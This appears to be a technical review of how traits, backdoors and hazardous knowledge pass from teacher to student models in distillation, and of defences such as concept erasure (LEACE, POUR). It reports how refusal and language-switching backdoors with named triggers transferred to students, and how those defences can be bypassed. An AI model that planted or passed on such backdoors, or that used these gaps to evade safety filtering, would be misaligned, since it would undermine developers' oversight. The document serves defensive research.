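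The students in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments learned something broader than a single steering vector. This matters because hazardous knowledge would be fairly safe if students could learn only one vector in this way, since no single vector could hold a laboratory protocol. For comparison, the researchers trained a steering vector directly on examples of their numerical function. On whole numbers it did as well as the student, with an $R^2$ of 0.39, but when they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's $R^2$ fell to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. In the letter-counting task, the teacher's training had included no counts from 11 to 15. The best vector got none of those counts right, while the student got 11.1% right.

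Blank and colleagues saw no transfer of preferences in three models when they trained all of the student's weights instead of low-rank adapters. Pre-training also updates all the weights, so this result may be reassuring. However, their students learned from sampled text, and there is some evidence that probabilities transmit traits more strongly than text does.

### Probabilities compared with sampled text

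Mansurov and colleagues trained all the weights of their students, and the teacher's probabilities still transferred a refusal backdoor that sampled text did not. They didn't sanitize the logits, so their experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would get past a filter. The student matched the teacher's probabilities for its top 1,000 tokens, including any that begin a refusal. Their most effective trigger consisted of common words ("name", "difference" and "many") that also appear in the harmless prompts. The teacher may have made refusals slightly more likely whenever one of these words appeared, in which case masking the words of a refusal might have blocked much of the transfer. With the invented word "BadMagic" as the trigger, the larger Gemma student refused 41.5% of the time, about half as often as with the common words.

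Whether more leaks through a teacher's probabilities or its sampled text depends on the trait or skill. The table compares students trained on each.

| What the teacher had | Measure | Probabilities | Sampled text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical function | $R^2$ | 0.38 (masked) | 0.00 | Dubiński and colleagues |
| French backdoor | French answers after a female name | 23.5% (masked) | up to 17.0%, with 50 times the data | Dubiński and colleagues |
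| Refusal backdoor | refusals after the common-word trigger, average of four students | 57.5% | 1.1% | Mansurov and colleagues |
| Benchmark knowledge | average gain on GPQA | 4.81 points | 4.81 points | Mansurov and colleagues |

The French backdoor result suggests that sampling slows transfer instead of preventing it. The student trained on sampled numbers gave its first French answers only after about 3.4 million examples. The comparison isn't exact, because this student's teacher used a steering vector instead of adapters. But pre-training involves far more data, so a developer can't count on sampling noise to hide a consistent signal at that scale.

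Mansurov and colleagues also tested whether number sequences alone could carry benchmark knowledge. Sampled numbers raised GPQA scores by 3.17 points on average. But in the one student tested with a control, numbers from a teacher with no benchmark training produced more than half of the gain, and the remaining 1.5 points amount to about three questions. The evidence is better for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the same student scored 8.9 points higher with the trained teacher's numbers than with the control's. This teacher was trained on separate practice questions, so the student must have gained some general ability at the test and not just memorized answers. The Gemma students gained almost nothing, perhaps because they already scored well. Most of the results come from single training runs.

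### Memorized answers in soft labels

A teacher's probabilities for some inputs can also reveal facts it has memorized about others. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) gave a GPT-2 teacher 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. There was no pattern to learn, so the teacher had to memorize the answers. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for 80% of the sequences classified 65.2% of the rest correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. A student trained on half of the sequences classified 52.4% of the rest correctly.

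They explain how this is possible using a simpler model, a linear teacher with $d$ weights $w$ that gives the logit $z=w\cdot x$ for an input $x$. Each logit the student sees gives one linear equation in the weights, so about $d$ independent inputs are enough to solve for $w$ and recover every answer the teacher memorized. The calculation is similar to recovering a masked logit from the hidden state in the previous section, but here the unknowns are the teacher's weights, and the equations come from different inputs. In a simulation with 1,600 weights and about 2,000 memorized examples, a student that saw four fifths of the examples recovered the answers to at least 99% of the rest.

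The student in this calculation has no starting weights, so this kind of leakage doesn't depend on a shared base model, but it does require enough equations. A language model has billions of weights, and no language model in these experiments, including Behrens and Zdeborová's GPT-2 student, recovered its teacher exactly. Behrens and Zdeborová also used a temperature of 20, which makes small differences between unlikely classes much more visible. At low temperatures the probabilities approach ordinary labels, and the leakage disappears.

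In a test directly relevant to masking, Behrens and Zdeborová used a small network with 100 classes and removed all training examples of one class, but left its entry in the probabilities for other examples. The student still did well on that class. When they kept the examples but set the class's entry to zero everywhere else, accuracy on that class collapsed, while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. Masking may therefore work well when the secret is the masked token itself. But setting the entry to zero also trained the student to avoid that class, and they didn't check whether raising the class's bias would restore its accuracy, as it had when Hinton and colleagues left the digit 3 out of a student's training data.

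### Where transfer failed

Transfer often fails when teacher and student come from different base models. Dubiński and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron on the letter-counting Qwen teacher's answers. It then scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model and 9.8% before training. Direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so Nemotron was able to learn the skill. Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano passed on animal preferences to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

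An unrelated student seems to provide weaker protection when the teacher passes on probabilities. These failures all involved sampled text, whereas Madl's masked token passed from Pythia to the separately trained RedPajama through matched distributions. The smaller students in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, which were not copies of the teacher's base model, also acquired the refusal backdoor, with the Gemma student refusing 56.5% of triggered prompts and the Qwen student 19.0%. Matching distributions token by token is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, so a developer who distills logits will often pick a student from the teacher's own family and lose some of the protection of an unrelated one.

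Distillation can also leave out much of what a teacher has memorized. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher on a million web passages, then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given 50 tokens, continued with exactly the next 50. The student memorized 0.07% of the passages, while a model of the same size with ordinary fine-tuning memorized 0.17%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher memorized and the ordinary model did not, the student memorized only 18.

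They attribute the difference to the loss. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give high probability to the exact next token, even in a passage it can't predict well. A distilled student that can't match the teacher's confidence can learn a flatter distribution instead. A student trained on the teacher's generated text memorized 50 of the teacher's memorized passages, 2.7 times as many as the student trained on probabilities. This is the reverse of the result for backdoors. The generated text probably contained some of the memorized passages word for word.

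This result is strong evidence about verbatim recall, since the student was trained on the passages and still didn't memorize them. It is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge, because a student that can explain a dangerous procedure in its own words would also pass this test. The distilled student was better than the ordinary model at predicting new text, so distillation seems to filter out exact wording while passing on general ability, which misuse mostly depends on.

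### Defences

**Dropping divergence tokens** requires a second teacher with a different trait, to show where the two disagree. For hazardous knowledge, this would naturally be a counterfactual or filtered teacher. But divergence tokens capture only disagreements about the most likely token, so the method suits sampled text better than probabilities. In the earlier example, the masked teacher gives "buffer" 75% and the counterfactual teacher gives it 70%. Both would choose "buffer", so the position stays in the loss and the student learns from the difference. *Trait-Direction Drift* also found roughly 30% of the signal outside the top five tokens of each sequence.

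**Liminal training**, a method from Yanagisawa and colleagues, penalizes the student early in training for moving away from the base model's predictions, then gradually removes the penalty. It suppressed trait transfer in small language models, but when Kitkana and Arora tried it on their digit classifier, accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 49.0%. The penalty slowed learning at first, but learning sped up again as the penalty faded. A permanent penalty might work better, though it would presumably also stop the student from learning much of what the developer wants.

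**Unsupervised discovery** aims to find a trait that nobody has named. Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, has one teacher generate several datasets on different tasks and fine-tunes the same base model on each. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while useful skills should vary with the task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets, the estimated trait direction is

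$$\hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

When two directions vary independently, this calculation divides each one's average change by its variance. Suppose a skill has an average change of 5 and a variance of 4, while a trait has an average change of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The skill's weight becomes 1.25 and the trait's becomes 100, so the estimate points almost entirely along the trait's direction.

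Subtracting this direction from a student's weight change removed animal preferences with little effect on task performance. Subtracting roughly five to eight times as much made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, so someone who didn't know the trait could identify it. All the tests used animal preferences in one model with 7 billion parameters, and Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

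STIFLE would probably miss hazardous knowledge. A teacher's knowledge of virology should affect its answers about biology much more than its summaries of the news, so the method would treat that knowledge as a skill and suppress it in the estimate. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less worrying because the student won't show it reliably. That makes sense for a disposition such as dishonesty, but not for hazardous knowledge, because a student that reveals it only when asked about pathogens is no safer.

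They also point out that earlier defences require the developer to know the trait. This is a serious weakness against hidden misalignment but less of one here, because a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge usually knows the subject and can write test questions about it. Kitkana and Arora's method of subtracting the trait's gradient from each update is therefore worth trying in language models. It was the only intervention that reduced their digit classifier to chance. It would need a second gradient, computed on hazardous text, but that gradient would also contain much ordinary chemistry and grammar, so subtracting it could slow harmless learning. The method also acts on the student's updates and leaves the signal unchanged.

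Blank and colleagues left the prompt about cats in place but removed the corresponding direction from the teacher's activations while it generated numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. The researchers could find the direction easily by running the same model with and without the prompt and subtracting the activations. A developer has no prompt that switches a teacher's knowledge of virology on and off, and would have to find the direction from examples of text about virology.

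## Erasing concept directions before hidden states are matched

Developers usually find a direction from examples by comparing averages. They label some passages as hazardous and others as harmless, run the teacher on both groups, and record its hidden state $h$ at one layer. The difference $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$ between the hazardous average $\mu_1$ and the harmless average $\mu_0$ estimates the concept direction. Blank and colleagues found their direction for cats the same way.

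### Removing a direction by projection

Projection subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along $\delta$, measured from the overall average $\mu$:

$$h'=h-\frac{\delta\cdot(h-\mu)}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta$$

The table shows four passages whose hidden states have only two entries. (The last column uses a method explained below.)

| Passage | Hidden state | After projection | After LEACE |
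|---|---|---|---|
| hazardous A | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| hazardous B | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| harmless C | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| harmless D | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The hidden states of the hazardous passages average (1, 0) and those of the harmless ones average (−1, 0), so $\delta=(2,0)$ and projection sets the first entry to zero. Before projection, subtracting the second entry from the first gives 1 for both hazardous passages and −1 for both harmless ones, so a linear probe can separate them perfectly. After projection, each hazardous passage has the same hidden state as a harmless one.

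Removing the direction that a trained probe uses, which here is (1, −1), leaves the hazardous passages with an average of (0.5, 0.5) and the harmless ones with (−0.5, −0.5), so a new probe can still beat a constant guess. An older method, Iterative Nullspace Projection, therefore trains a new probe after each projection and projects again. *LEACE* (2023) tested this method on part-of-speech tags in BERT. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still partly recover the tags. The paper's own method needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

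### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* proves that a concept is linearly guarded, meaning no linear predictor of it beats a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average hidden state.

Suppose both classes have the same average hidden state $\mu$. Any linear predictor $b+w\cdot h$ then has the same average prediction, $b+w\cdot\mu$, on each class. For a convex loss such as log loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average prediction (Jensen's inequality), so the predictor does no better than always predicting $b+w\cdot\mu$.

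Now suppose the averages differ. Let $Y$ be 1 for hazardous passages and 0 for harmless ones, and let $\pi$ be the share that are hazardous. The best constant guess has $w=0$ and predicts $\pi$ every time. At that point, the derivative of the average log loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\pi-Y)\,h]=-\mathrm{Cov}(h,Y)=-\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

This isn't zero, so moving $w$ slightly towards $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, and the concept is not guarded. The same formula shows that if the averages are equal, the label has zero covariance with every entry of the hidden state.

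LEACE's proof covers only linear predictors. In one test on tweets, a nonlinear classifier still identified the writer's dialect 84.5% of the time after LEACE, compared with 88.0% before, according to *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*.

### The LEACE formula

A linear map guards the concept if it sends $\delta$ to zero. Many maps do this, including one that sends every hidden state to zero and destroys all the other information too. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) picks the one that changes the hidden states least:

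$$r(h)=h-\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ *whitens* them, which makes their entries uncorrelated with equal variance. The matrix $\Pi$ is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened concept direction $\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta$, so it keeps only the part of the whitened state that predicts the label. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from $h$. If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse replaces it. With more than two classes, $\Pi$ projects onto the space spanned by all the whitened differences between class averages, so erasing 18 part-of-speech tags removes 17 dimensions.

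For two classes the formula simplifies to

$$r(h)=h-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

LEACE therefore moves each state along $\delta$, as ordinary projection does, but the distance depends on all of the state's entries. In the example, LEACE subtracts the difference between the two entries from the first entry, which moves every passage by 1. Ordinary projection moves passages A and D by 2 and does not move the others. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for projection.

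LEACE minimizes this average, $\mathbb{E}\lVert r(h)-h\rVert^2$, among all linear maps with a constant term that make the class averages equal. The same map is optimal even if the measure of change weights some directions more than others. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

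### Erasing one layer or all of them

Erasing a concept at one layer may not keep it out of later ones. The next layer is nonlinear and can turn a nonlinear trace of the concept back into a linear one. In the earlier example of two bits that either match or differ, one hidden layer would be enough to do this. *LEACE* erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and found that the model's predictions barely changed until layer 8, with the largest drop at layer 11. *LEACE* concludes that BERT uses part of speech mainly in layer 11, but later layers may also have rebuilt some of what the early erasures removed.

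*Concept scrubbing* erases the concept at every layer. The developer fits LEACE to the first layer's states, erases the concept there, passes the erased states to the second layer, fits LEACE again, and repeats this through the last layer. The order matters because each erasure changes the states in all later layers. A map fitted to the original model's tenth layer might not make the averages equal after the concept has been erased from the first nine.

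The developer has to decide whether the erased states should feed back into the teacher. If the teacher runs normally and the developer erases only copies of its states, the copies are guarded even against a linear predictor that reads every layer at once, because the concept's classes have equal averages in each layer. But the teacher still computes its logits from the unerased states. Scrubbing feeds the erased states back, which changes the logits too but makes the teacher's predictions worse. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. In Pythia 6.9B, the loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 achieved by predicting tokens from their frequency alone. Erasing random directions instead had almost no effect on either model.

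Erasing a hazardous subject would presumably do less damage than erasing part of speech, which matters for nearly every word. The paper leaves tests of such narrow concepts to future work.

### Matching the student to erased states

In 2022, Gupta and colleagues gave up on matching hidden states because biased ones were hard to amend. A year later, LEACE provided a formula for amending them. If $s$ is the student's hidden state, the loss becomes

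$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erased}}=\frac{1}{d}\,\bigl\lVert A\,s-r(h)\bigr\rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the teacher's width and $A$ is the usual learned map from the student's space to the teacher's, which the developer discards after training.

A learned map $A$ can defeat the erasure completely. Suppose the student's hidden state is an exact copy of the teacher's *unerased* state. LEACE is a linear map plus a constant, so $A$ can learn to do the erasing (with a constant term if $\mu$ isn't zero), and the loss falls to zero. In the example, $A$ turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(x_2,x_2)$. The developer then discards $A$ and keeps a student whose hidden states perfectly separate hazardous from harmless passages.

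A student narrower than its teacher has less room to store the concept, since any capacity it uses for the concept is unavailable for matching everything else. But the map can still multiply one of the student's entries by zero, and the student can then store the concept in that entry without worsening the match.

Matching the erased hidden states does not train the student to represent the concept, but other losses may. If the student also matches the teacher's original logits, it needs whatever information those logits depend on. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) relates the distance between two models' logits to the similarity of their representations, including the concepts that are linearly readable in them. Matching the logits closely may therefore teach the student a direction that the developer erased from the hidden-state target.

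**Direct matching** removes the learned map and uses the loss $\lVert s-r(h)\rVert^2$, which requires a student of the same width. Passages A and C in the example now have the same target, (1, 1). If the student marks hazardous passages by adding $\varepsilon$ to one entry, this adds $\varepsilon^2$ to the loss on each. The penalty discourages only a strong signal, and later layers can amplify a weak one. The student can also store the concept in layers that the loss doesn't cover. *LEACE* raises the related question of whether gradient descent would get around erasure built into training by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

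**A fixed map** works when the teacher and student have different widths. *RAPID* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) multiplies the teacher's state by a fixed random matrix $B$ that shrinks it to the student's width. Applied to erased states, its loss would be $\lVert s-B\,r(h)\rVert^2$. The target stays linearly guarded because a fixed linear map keeps equal class averages equal. Swift and Psounis fixed the matrix to avoid the overhead of training it and to prevent what they call *dilution*, in which a learned map does part of the matching and the developer then discards it.

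Their students did about as well with fixed maps as with learned ones. The average score over four benchmarks differed by at most 0.15 percentage points when matching one state per layer, and by up to 1.67 points when matching more activations. However, many scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so this is weak evidence that fixed maps work as well as learned ones. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports that mapping the teacher's features was less effective than mapping the student's.

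**An orthogonal map** is a compromise in which the map is learned but must preserve the distances between the student's states. Miles, Elezi and Deng (2024) used this constraint for image models in *VkD* because they worried that a more expressive map would take a shortcut to a low loss. *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation* (2023) had described a similar problem, in which the map learns features that the student lacks. The constraint also prevents the map from erasing the concept. The unerased states of A and C are 2 apart but share a target, so no distance-preserving map can send both to it.

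A developer could also penalize the unwanted direction in the student. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* limited how far a student moved along a known trait direction during training, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. *Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (Raza, Tariq and Son, 2026) does something similar for image classifiers. It looks for features, such as texture, that the teacher relied on early in training and later outgrew, and penalizes the student for using the four main directions among them.

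In one pair of networks, the student's features had an average cosine of −0.36 with the shortcut direction, compared with 0.00 after ordinary distillation. A probe can read a direction whatever its sign, so this would not be erasure, although Raza and colleagues count it as success. When teacher and student differ in width, they compute the penalty after applying a learned map, which they later discard, so the map could satisfy the penalty while the student keeps the shortcut.

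### POUR: forgetting one image class

*POUR*, published in November 2025, is the nearest anyone has come to implementing the erased loss. It makes an image classifier forget one class $u$. The classifier's last layer has a weight vector $w_u$ for that class, and the method treats it as the concept direction:

$$P=I-\frac{w_u w_u^\top}{\lVert w_u\rVert^2}$$

The simpler version, POUR-P, inserts this projection just before the last layer. The distilled version, POUR-D, trains a student to produce the projected features itself. If $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the feature extractors of teacher and student, the loss for an image $x$ is

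$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POUR-D}}(x)=\lVert f_S(x)-P f_T(x)\rVert^2$$

The student starts as the original model and trains only on images of the forgotten class. It has the same width as the teacher, so the loss matches their hidden states directly, without a learned map.

The paper calls the method "provably optimal" on the basis of *neural collapse*, a pattern that appears in classifiers trained long after they fit their training data. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the points for $C$ classes spread out evenly, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. Each class's weight vector in the last layer lines up with that class's features.

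With four classes, the points form a regular tetrahedron. Projecting out the direction of one corner leaves the other three points with inner products of $-\tfrac13-\tfrac19=-\tfrac49$ and squared lengths of $1-\tfrac19=\tfrac89$. The cosine between any two of them is therefore $-\tfrac12$, so they form an equilateral triangle, the arrangement a three-class model would have learned. The projected features also meet the condition for linear guardedness, since the forgotten class and the remaining classes as a group both average zero. However, the forgotten class is the only one whose features are all near zero, so a nonlinear classifier could recognize it by their short length.

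The proof assumes nearly perfect training accuracy, a network with ample capacity, cross-entropy loss with weight decay, equally common classes, and at least $C-1$ feature dimensions. It also assumes that the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, and that these clouds are all the same size. Language models don't fit these assumptions. If each token counts as a class, there are about 150,000 classes but only a few thousand dimensions, and some tokens are far more common than others.

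Even for image classifiers, the match with a retrained model holds only for the retained classes. The theory predicts a uniform guess among the remaining classes on forgotten images, but the retrained models in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' experiments classified most automobiles as trucks.

The table gives the main results. The last column measures how closely the features match those of a retrained model. It is the harmonic mean of the CKA similarities on forgotten and retained images, and 1 is a perfect match.

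| Dataset and model | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on forgotten class | Match with retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 94.47% | 95.03% | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, POUR-P | 94.97% | 0.00% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, POUR-D | 92.86% | 0.37% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuned on retained classes | 93.96% | 0.00% | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 77.69% | 92.00% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, POUR-D | 73.44% | 1.00% | 0.65 |
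| PathMNIST (tissue images), original | 87.49% | 96.83% | not reported |
| PathMNIST, POUR-D | 81.09% | 7.88% | not reported |

POUR-D nearly eliminated the class on both CIFAR datasets as measured by accuracy, but its features moved only slightly closer to those of a model retrained without the class on CIFAR-10, and slightly further away on CIFAR-100. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, training changed the student's features a great deal but brought them only slightly closer to the retrained model's. Their similarity to the original model's features fell from 1 to 0.23, while their similarity to the retrained model's rose only from 0.26 to 0.31. On CIFAR-10, POUR-D still beat the other methods that used only forgotten images, but ordinary fine-tuning on the retained images did much better than any of them.

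POUR-P leaves the feature extractor unchanged, so deleting the projection restores the original model. On CIFAR-100, an attack that used the features to detect training images succeeded 62% of the time both before and after POUR-P, compared with 46% after POUR-D. A student trained on the unprojected features would have received all the teacher's information about the class.

The researchers also tried the projection on CLIP, a general model of images and text, using the text representation of a class name as the direction. This test is closer to the case of a developer who can describe a subject but has no output weight for it. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6% for bison, but only from 94% to 22% for fire salamanders.

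### From one class to a body of knowledge

An image class has a label on every picture and a weight vector in the last layer. Hazardous knowledge has neither, so the developer has to choose what to label. Erasing the subject of each passage, which is the obvious thing to label, doesn't erase the teacher's knowledge of that subject. In the four-passage example, suppose the second entry determines which reagent the teacher predicts next. Both projection and LEACE leave this entry unchanged. A linear classifier can no longer identify hazardous passages from the erased states, but the student still learns the dangerous information, which is the difference between passages A and B.

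The developer could instead label individual facts or steps. Each new class can remove one more dimension, so a few dozen labels would remove only a small part of a hidden state with 2,560 entries. Thousands might remove most of it, including much of the ordinary chemistry information stored in the same dimensions. Someone would also have to write down every hazardous fact to label it, and that list would be dangerous.

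Hazardous subjects also overlap with useful ones. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this forces a choice. Suppose a share $q$ of the passages are about biology, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average hidden states of biology and other passages. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the shares of each group that are hazardous, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances between hidden state and hazard label within each group. Then

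$$\mathrm{Cov}(h,Y)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

LEACE makes the left side zero. Hazardous passages are more common in biology, so $\rho_1-\rho_0$ is positive. If a linear probe can still distinguish biology from other subjects in the erased states, then $m_1\neq m_0$ and the last term isn't zero. At least one of $c_0$ and $c_1$ must then be nonzero to cancel it, so a linear probe can still detect hazardous passages within that group. This can be avoided only if the erased states also lose the linear signal for biology.

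The experiment used chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the useful label and a chest tube as the sensitive one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, versus 11% of those without. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The proposed alternative erases the concept separately within each diagnosis group, which removes at most two dimensions and recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost. This is probably the better target for hazardous knowledge too, because the student is supposed to learn biology. It would still leave the difference between A and B.

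An experiment on biographies in *LEACE* shows what can happen when a model trains on erased states, as a student would. Before erasure, a classifier correctly identified the professions of men and women in the same profession at different rates, with a gap of 0.198 on a summary measure. Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084, but refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised it to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could detect gender in them overall.

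LEACE also guarantees equal averages only on the passages the developer used to fit it. He, Li and colleagues show that the difference that remains on new data shrinks as the sample grows relative to the width of the hidden state. A developer can collect millions of tokens, so sampling error may not matter much. A bigger worry is that pre-training text may discuss the hazard in a language or subfield missing from the labelled sample, where the averages could differ in another direction.

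It's also unclear whether the concept should disappear entirely, since the counterfactual teacher would presumably still recognize the subject. On CIFAR-100, a retrained model's features for the forgotten class had a similarity of 0.60 to the original model's, compared with 0.26 on CIFAR-10, presumably because it learned similar features from some of the other 99 classes. Erasing the subject removes this harmless understanding too, so the erased state may reveal less about the subject, and more about the erasure procedure, than the counterfactual teacher's state does.

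## What linear erasure leaves behind, and what perfect erasure costs

After LEACE, every class has the same average hidden state, and no linear predictor can recover the concept. But the classes can still differ in other ways, and a student trained on the erased states is a deep nonlinear network, so it may be able to learn the concept from those differences.

### A concept with nothing to erase

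In the previous section's four-passage example, LEACE happened to remove the concept completely, because each hazardous passage ended up with the same hidden state as a harmless one. LEACE removes nothing from the next four passages. Each is hazardous exactly when the two entries of its hidden state have the same sign, which is the exclusive-or pattern from the earlier example of two bits that match or differ.

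| Passage | Hidden state | After LEACE | Size of the entries' sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| hazardous A | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| hazardous B | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 2 |
| harmless C | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| harmless D | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Both classes average (0, 0), so LEACE has no direction to remove and returns every state unchanged. The concept is already linearly guarded, yet the hidden state carries the full bit of information about it. A network with two hidden units can recover that bit perfectly. One unit computes $\max(0,h_1+h_2)$, the other computes $\max(0,-h_1-h_2)$, and their sum is 2 for hazardous passages and 0 for harmless ones.

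Real representations show a similar gap. He and colleagues erased attributes from four image encoders' representations of face photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes. They then measured how well classifiers could still detect the erased attributes, using AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

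The student's next layer can rebuild the concept, as the two-unit network does, and training favors this if the concept helps lower any other part of the student's loss.

### The softmax is nonlinear too

A developer might try to avoid this by erasing the concept at the last layer, where only the output matrix and the softmax remain. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows when this works for *log-linear* models, which compute linear scores and turn them into probabilities with a softmax.

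If the final classifier has only two classes, erasure protects the concept. The classifier's prediction depends only on which side of a flat boundary the hidden state falls on, so guessing the concept from that prediction amounts to applying a linear classifier to the hidden state. Guardedness means that no linear classifier can succeed at this. The proof covers a simplified family of models that output one fixed probability on each side of the boundary.

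The protection can fail with more classes, as the exclusive-or pattern shows. If four classes have the weight vectors $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$, passage A, at (1, 1), has logits of $2\alpha$, 0, $-2\alpha$ and 0. At $\alpha=5$ the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.9999, and each of the other passages gets its own class in the same way. The logits are linear in the hidden state, so they contain no linear trace of the hazard. The predicted classes do contain one, because the first and third occur only for hazardous passages. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a similar construction works whenever flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

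In a language model, the classes are tokens. If the first and third tokens were the names of two dangerous reagents and the others were "buffer" and "sample", a student with perfectly guarded final states could still output the name of a reagent in all the hazardous passages and no others.

To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies with an older linear eraser, RLACE. The predictions of ordinary classifiers that distinguished two professions contained little information about gender. They then trained softmax classifiers whose labels had no assigned meaning, choosing the weights so that a second linear model could infer gender from the label alone. With four to eight labels, the second model recovered almost all of the gender information.

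This shows that a leaking classifier exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would find it. However, distillation may be closer to the second experiment than to the first. If the student also trains on the teacher's uncleaned logits, distinguishing hazardous passages from harmless ones lowers its loss, so training pushes it towards a classifier that leaks.

### Erasers that use the label

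LEACE needs labels only during fitting, and afterwards applies the same map to every hidden state. EleutherAI, the research group behind it, also derived a version called O-LEACE that uses the true label of every state it changes. When the two classes are equally common, O-LEACE subtracts $\delta/2$ from each hazardous state and adds $\delta/2$ to each harmless one, where $\delta$ is the hazardous average minus the harmless average. No other edit achieves linear guardedness with a smaller average squared change. But EleutherAI recommends against training deep networks on the edited states, because O-LEACE can make the concept easier for those networks to detect.

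Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has a single entry, which is 0 or 1 equally often in harmless passages but is 1 in three quarters of hazardous ones. If the classes are equally common, the best guess of the class from the state is right 62.5% of the time. The class averages differ by 0.25, so O-LEACE moves the harmless states to 0.125 and 1.125 and the hazardous ones to −0.125 and 0.875. Both classes now average 0.625, as linear guardedness requires, but they no longer share any value, so a nonlinear network can tell them apart every time. Plain LEACE would move every state to 0.625, which destroys all the information in the state but adds none about the class.

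LEACE computes its output from the hidden state alone, so by the data-processing inequality the output can't contain more information about the concept than the hidden state does. O-LEACE also takes the concept label as input, and traces of the label can end up in its output. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch often extracted the concept better from O-LEACE's output than from the original data. EleutherAI suspects that the method is most useful for editing a frozen model, which can't adapt to these traces. A distillation student is still being trained, so it can learn to use them.

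The damage from a label-dependent edit depends on what the label records. The student can usually infer a passage's subject from the text, even without the label. But if the label records information that only the teacher has, such as which of two reagents works, the edit can put that information into the student's target.

### What the state reveals once the text is known

In November 2026, He and colleagues described another weakness, *conditional leakage*, in which someone who already knows a related label can learn about a sensitive attribute from a representation. In their simplest example, the label $W$ and the attribute $A$ are independent fair bits, and the erased state is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The state is independent of $A$, but anyone who also knows $W$ can use it to recover $A$ exactly.

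A student is always in this position, because it reads the text. Suppose a passage makes clear which of two methods it describes, and the hidden state records whether that method and the right reagent have the same number. The student can learn nothing about the reagent from the state alone, but it can identify the reagent by combining the state with the passage. For a distillation target, independence therefore has to hold *given the text*, as in the earlier coin-toss test.

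He and colleagues measured this leakage in the chest X-ray experiment from the previous section. The table gives AUROC scores for a medical image encoder. The goal is to hide the presence of a chest tube while preserving the diagnosis of a collapsed lung.

| Measure | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
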